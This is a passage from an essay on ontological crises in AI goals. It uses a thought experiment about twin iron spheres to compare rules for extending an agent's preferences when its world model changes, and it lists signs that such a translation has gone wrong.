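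Wentworth and Lorell's work on shared concepts gives a more general reason why the polish translates and the identity of the sphere doesn't. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who predict the same observations but explain them by different hidden quantities. Each agent's hidden quantities have to account for any connection between two chosen observations. When can the first agent be certain that its own quantity is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent uses? They prove that it can if and only if its quantity meets two conditions:

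- **Mediation.** Once you know the quantity, neither observation tells you anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to work the quantity out.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. You can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and two portions that are far enough apart have nothing else in common.

Suppose the spheres on a ring always match, and the agent's observations are a glance at its feet and a glance ahead. Whether the iron is polished meets both conditions, because either glance reveals it and the glances have nothing else in common. The number of spheres and which one is Castor both fail the redundancy condition, because a glance at a polished surface reveals neither. A second agent could leave both out of its model and predict every glance just as well.

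*Condensation*, an exposition of a theory by Sam Eisenstat, reaches a similar result by asking how to store answers so that they are easy to look up. A clerk keeps notebooks, each marked with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook relevant to a visitor's questions. According to the theory, two people who organise the same data well by this standard can translate between their concepts. The clerk needs only one notebook for "is the near surface polished?" and "is the far one polished?" if the spheres always match, but two if they can differ independently. So whether a good set of concepts has separate entries for the two spheres depends on the laws, as empirical equivalence does.

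Problems start when the agent merges a state in which the spheres differ with the state in which they are swapped. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses when one may merge states and actions that a symmetry exchanges. For the merger to be exact, the merged state-action pairs must earn the same reward and lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities. Merging "only Castor polished" with "only Pollux polished" meets this condition if the agent's goal depends only on how many spheres are polished. It fails if the agent wants Castor polished, because the first state then earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0.

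### From one sphere to two

Now suppose the agent starts with the one-sphere model and a goal that scores "polished" 1 and "dull" 0, and then discovers a second sphere. "Both polished" gets 1 and "neither polished" gets 0, for the same reason as before. The old model has no state like the other two, in which only one sphere is polished, so the agent has to give them scores.

De Blanc's criterion can't translate the goal between the two descriptions. The one-sphere model excludes the pair of surfaces that the agent sees in "only Castor polished", just as it excludes coins that land differently. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is therefore infinite for every pair of maps, so the criterion can't pick a best pair.

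We can repair this by supposing that each glance is independently wrong one time in a hundred. Under the one-sphere model, the odd pair can then be an error, and the divergence becomes finite. For the observations made in "only Castor polished", it is about 4.50 if φ takes this state wholly to "polished" or wholly to "dull", and about 4.43 if φ divides it equally. The equal division therefore fits best, and the state gets a score of a half, though De Blanc's terms for the effects of actions might change that figure. But all three fits are very poor, and the equal division is best only because it spreads probability over two kinds of sensor error. That is no reason to think that a universe with one dull sphere is half as good as a universe with no dull spheres.

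*How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* gives a general argument that no formula could settle this. Suppose someone trains an agent to make diamonds, and every atom of carbon in its training is carbon-12. It then finds some carbon-13, a heavier form of the same element. The training doesn't determine whether the agent should make diamonds out of that too, because counting carbon-13 as carbon and counting it as a different, useless element both fit the training perfectly. Any method that chooses between them relies on an extra assumption that the agent's preferences in the old model don't supply. The essay recommends looking at what the diamonds are for, at the agent's other goals, and at how its designer would want its preferences to extend.

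The agent's designer could ask the same things about the spheres. If the point of polishing was to stop iron rusting, each polished sphere is a gain and half the result is worth about half as much. If the spheres are the two mirrors of an instrument that needs both, one polished sphere is worth nothing. And if the agent lives on Castor and simply likes the look of the ground, Pollux doesn't matter. These reasons lead to different rules for the missing scores:

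| Rule | Both polished | Only Castor polished | Only Pollux polished | Neither polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total: count the polished spheres | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average: the polished share of the spheres | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Worse-off: score the duller sphere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One chosen sphere, here Castor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

De Blanc's method could produce any of the last three, depending on how the map divides the two middle states. It could never produce the total, because every new score is an average of old ones, and an average of 1s and 0s can't be 2.

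His ban on labels also limits how a goal can single out one sphere. Suppose the agent can walk between the spheres. Swapping the names turns "the agent is on Castor and only Castor is polished" into "the agent is on Pollux and only Pollux is polished", so φ has to treat them alike. The goal of polishing whichever sphere the agent is on meets this requirement, but the goal of keeping Castor polished wherever the agent goes does not, unless the model also records where the agent started.

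Other work constrains the missing scores without fixing them. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study agents who come to see their options in finer detail, as when a baker realises that "half the orange" could mean the half with the rind. They require the value an agent gives an option now to equal the value it expects to give that option after thinking about it more closely. An agent that expects to end up scoring "only Castor polished" at 0.5 should therefore score it at 0.5 already, but the principle equally allows a score of 0 or 1 if that is where the agent expects to end up.

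*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) goes further by assuming that, with high probability, states the agent didn't know about are worth less than the average of those it did. If we read that as a limit on scores, an agent that knew only "polished" and "dull" would have to score both new states below a half. That narrowly rules out the average rule, along with any rule that scores a single polished sphere at 1. The assumption is meant to make learning tractable and isn't a reason to value one polished sphere less.

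*Constituting What Counts* would divide the work differently, with people settling what the lasting objects are and machines inferring what happens to them. It gives people this role because they are accountable for the result and have a stake in the situation, without claiming that machines are incapable of it. On the ring, a person would decide whether a walker who has gone two miles is back at the same sphere. The person knows no more than the agent about how many spheres there are, but the missing scores depend at least as much on what someone wants from the spheres as on how many there are.

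### Half a tin of polish

An example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose there is only enough polish for one sphere, and each inhabitant has half a tin. In option A, they use all the polish on one sphere, which is then certain to be polished. In option B, each inhabitant thins its half and covers its own sphere. Thinned polish works only at certain temperatures. The spheres are always at the same temperature, so it works on both with probability 0.4 and otherwise on neither.

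Under the total rule, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.4 × 2, or 0.8. Under the average rule, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.4. A is better under both rules, which always agree when there are two spheres because the average is half the total. Under the worse-off rule, A is worth 0, since one sphere is certain to stay dull, and B is worth 0.4. If only Castor matters, A is worth 1 when Castor is polished and 0 otherwise, and B is worth 0.4.

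Apart from the total rule's factor of two, the rules differ only in how they score A, because B leaves the spheres matching whatever happens. Let v be the score of a state with one polished sphere, on a scale where "both polished" scores 1. Then A is better than B exactly when v is more than 0.4.

Suppose the agent can't decide between the average rule and the worse-off rule, and gives each a probability of one half. For now, A is worth 0.25 to it and B is worth 0.4, so it would choose B. If it works out which rule it accepts before choosing, half the time it will take A, worth 0.5, and half the time B, worth 0.4. The average is 0.45, so it gains 0.05 by thinking first. London and Mohseni prove more generally that it is better to refine your values before you act under fairly broad conditions, such as that you think the finer options might differ in value.

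Twins who always decide alike can't carry out A, however. Suppose the agent decides to give its polish away. It sets off east with its half-tin as its twin sets off east with the other half. Two miles later each leaves its polish on the other's sphere, so each sphere still has half a tin. Any plan the agent makes ends the same way, with both spheres polished or neither.

Chance can separate the twins if their coins are independent. If each tosses a fair coin once and gives its half-tin away on heads, exactly one of them gives it away half the time. A biased coin does worse, because if each gives with probability r, the chance that exactly one does is 2r(1 − r), which is largest when r is 1/2. They could also keep tossing until their coins differ and only then move the polish. But as *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains for identical processors on a ring, coin tosses can't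 guarantee that one of them will be singled out by any fixed time. If they could, we could fix the results of all the tosses in advance and get a deterministic method that works, which Angluin's argument rules out.

Option A is therefore available only where independent chance events can happen at paired places, and in those cases the two descriptions were never empirically equivalent. Where they are equivalent, the agent never faces a choice that depends on v, and it could have the wrong value of v for its whole life.

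### When the number itself is in doubt

The total and average rules can rank options differently even when the spheres don't differ, if the agent is unsure how many spheres there are. Suppose it gives each model a probability of one half, and a full polish on one sphere is worth 1. Option X gives the sphere a full polish if there is only one, and does nothing if there are two. Option Y does nothing if there is one sphere, and gives each sphere 0.6 of a full polish if there are two.

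X is worth 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, by every rule. By the total rule, Y is worth 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6, so the agent should choose Y. By the average rule, Y is worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so the agent should choose X. Because the two spheres match, the worse-off rule and the rule that only Castor matters also give Y 0.3. The factor of two made no difference to the choice between A and B, but it determines the choice between X and Y.

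| Rule | Option A | Option B | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Worse-off | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Castor only | 1 or 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The result also depends on the agent's credence c in the one-sphere model. The total rule favours Y when c is less than about 0.55, and the average rule favours Y when c is less than 0.375. Between those values, the two rules favour different actions.

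De Blanc's method implicitly favors the average rule. Suppose the programmer starts with the two-sphere model and the total rule, so that "both polished" scores 2. The map pairs the one-sphere state "polished" with "both polished", so "polished" also scores 2, despite having only one sphere. If full polish on the only sphere is worth as much as full polish on both, X is worth 1 and Y is still worth 0.6, so the agent chooses X, contrary to the rule it started with. To keep the total rule, a programmer has to count the spheres in each model separately instead of using the map.

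The same split appears in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads they wake her once, and if tails they wake her twice, giving her a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. Each time she wakes, they offer her a ticket that costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) treats her wakings as separate agents who care about one another, and finds that they should bet differently depending on whether they add up their winnings or average them.

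If they add the payoffs from the two wakings, they lose x on heads and gain 2(1 − x) on tails, so the ticket is worth buying below £0.67. If they average the payoffs, they gain 1 − x on tails, so they should pay no more than £0.50. The agent on the ring has the same problem, with two spheres in place of two wakings.

The total rule has a further problem with the rings, because they can be any length. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that there is one sphere and gives 1 per cent to a ring of a thousand, and Y now gives each of the thousand 0.6 of a full polish. X is worth 0.99 and Y is worth 6. If the rings are empirically equivalent, the agent can never find evidence to reduce that 1 per cent. If the agent instead gives a probability of 1/2 to two spheres, 1/4 to four, 1/8 to eight and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the expected number of spheres, so the expected number is infinite.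 An agent that uses the total rule would then give an infinite expected value to any action with a fixed chance of polishing every sphere.

### Which rule goes with which count

Whether the agent should care about any of this depends on which of the five answers about the number of spheres is right.

If there is no fact about the number, the one-sphere and two-sphere descriptions state the same facts, so switching between them must not change how the agent ranks anything. The total rule breaks this requirement when the agent also values something it doesn't count by the sphere. Suppose it gives a score of 1.5 to a silent ring, and polishing is noisy. In the two-sphere description, polishing both spheres scores 2, so the agent should polish. In the one-sphere description, the same act scores 1, so the agent should stay silent instead of polishing, even though it has learned nothing new. The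 average and worse-off rules meet the requirement, since a ring whose spheres match gets the same score however many spheres we describe it as having. A rule that scores polish per mile of ring also meets it.

On this view, X and Y aren't properly described either, because nothing could happen that would make only one of them pay out. Before choosing, the agent would have to ask what the options do to the iron.

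If the two descriptions state different facts, as they do for someone who takes the number of spheres as basic, then credence and count both matter. The total rule fits this view well, because a second sphere is a second thing that could be polished. Anyone with a reason to care about proportions can still use the average rule. The rule of one chosen sphere is also available, because Castor and Pollux each have a thisness that the goal can be about.

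If the laws allow independent chance, the agent should also test before it chooses. Watching the coins for ten days will almost certainly show whether there is one sphere or two. This raises the expected value of its choice from 0.6 to about 1.1 by the total rule, and from 0.5 to about 0.8 by the average rule. If they don't, its choice will always depend on its initial credence.

On the view that the number of spheres depends on what would happen if one sphere changed, the verdicts are the same when the laws allow one side to change without the other. In that case, it also matters that "only Castor polished" is scored correctly, because that state could come about.

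If an agent thinks Black's universe contains one sphere in two places, the total rule gives it no reason to keep both regions polished. While both are polished, there is one polished sphere. If one region goes dull, the regions differ, so there are now two spheres, and one of them is polished. The number of polished spheres is 1 in both cases. To have a reason to prevent the change, the agent would have to count polished surface instead of spheres, as Calosi and Varzi's speaker A separates the number of things from the amount of stuff.

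Hawley's description replaces the two spheres with one scattered object that fills two regions, which suggests different rules again. We don't usually call a table polished if half of it is dull, and by that standard the worse-off rule is the natural one. The average rule would suit someone who thinks a table can be half polished. It is hard to see what the rule of one chosen sphere could mean here, since there are no separate spheres to choose from.

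### Signs that a translation has gone wrong

LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, an article on the term, warns that changes in an agent's model of the world could go undetected until they go wrong. On a ring where the spheres always match, a bad translation could stay hidden forever, so it is better to check for the signs before the agent starts work:

- **The ranking changed although the agent observed nothing new.** If the agent stopped polishing when it went from "two spheres" to "one sphere", it is counting something that belongs to the description. This is an error only if the descriptions state the same facts.
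- **A state in which the spheres match has changed places.** "Both polished" should still be better than "neither polished" after a translation in either direction, whatever rule the agent uses.
- **Nobody can say who chose the score of a state that the old model lacked.** Such a score may come from sensor errors, as the half did above, or from the place where a search program happened to start. Run the search again from somewhere else and see whether the score is the same.
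- **A round trip loses something the goal was about.** Translate a goal of keeping Castor polished into the one-sphere model and back by the average rule. "Only Castor polished" and "only Pollux polished" started at 1 and 0 and both come back as 0.5. The agent should keep a copy of the old goal in case it has to return to the old model.
- **Swapping the names changes a score in a goal that never mentioned a particular sphere.** The translation has then added a preference for Castor that nobody asked for.
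- **The agent's plan needs its twin to do something different.** Under deterministic laws, the two will set off at the same moment and swap half-tins.
- **The choice depends on a number that no observation could check.** If a 1 per cent credence in a thousand spheres settles what the agent does on a ring where it can only ever see one or two, look again at whether the total rule is what its designer meant.
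- **Nobody tried the goal on a state in which the spheres differ.** Before one sphere goes dull, ask the agent which it would prefer, A or B, and compare the answer with what its designer wanted the polish for.
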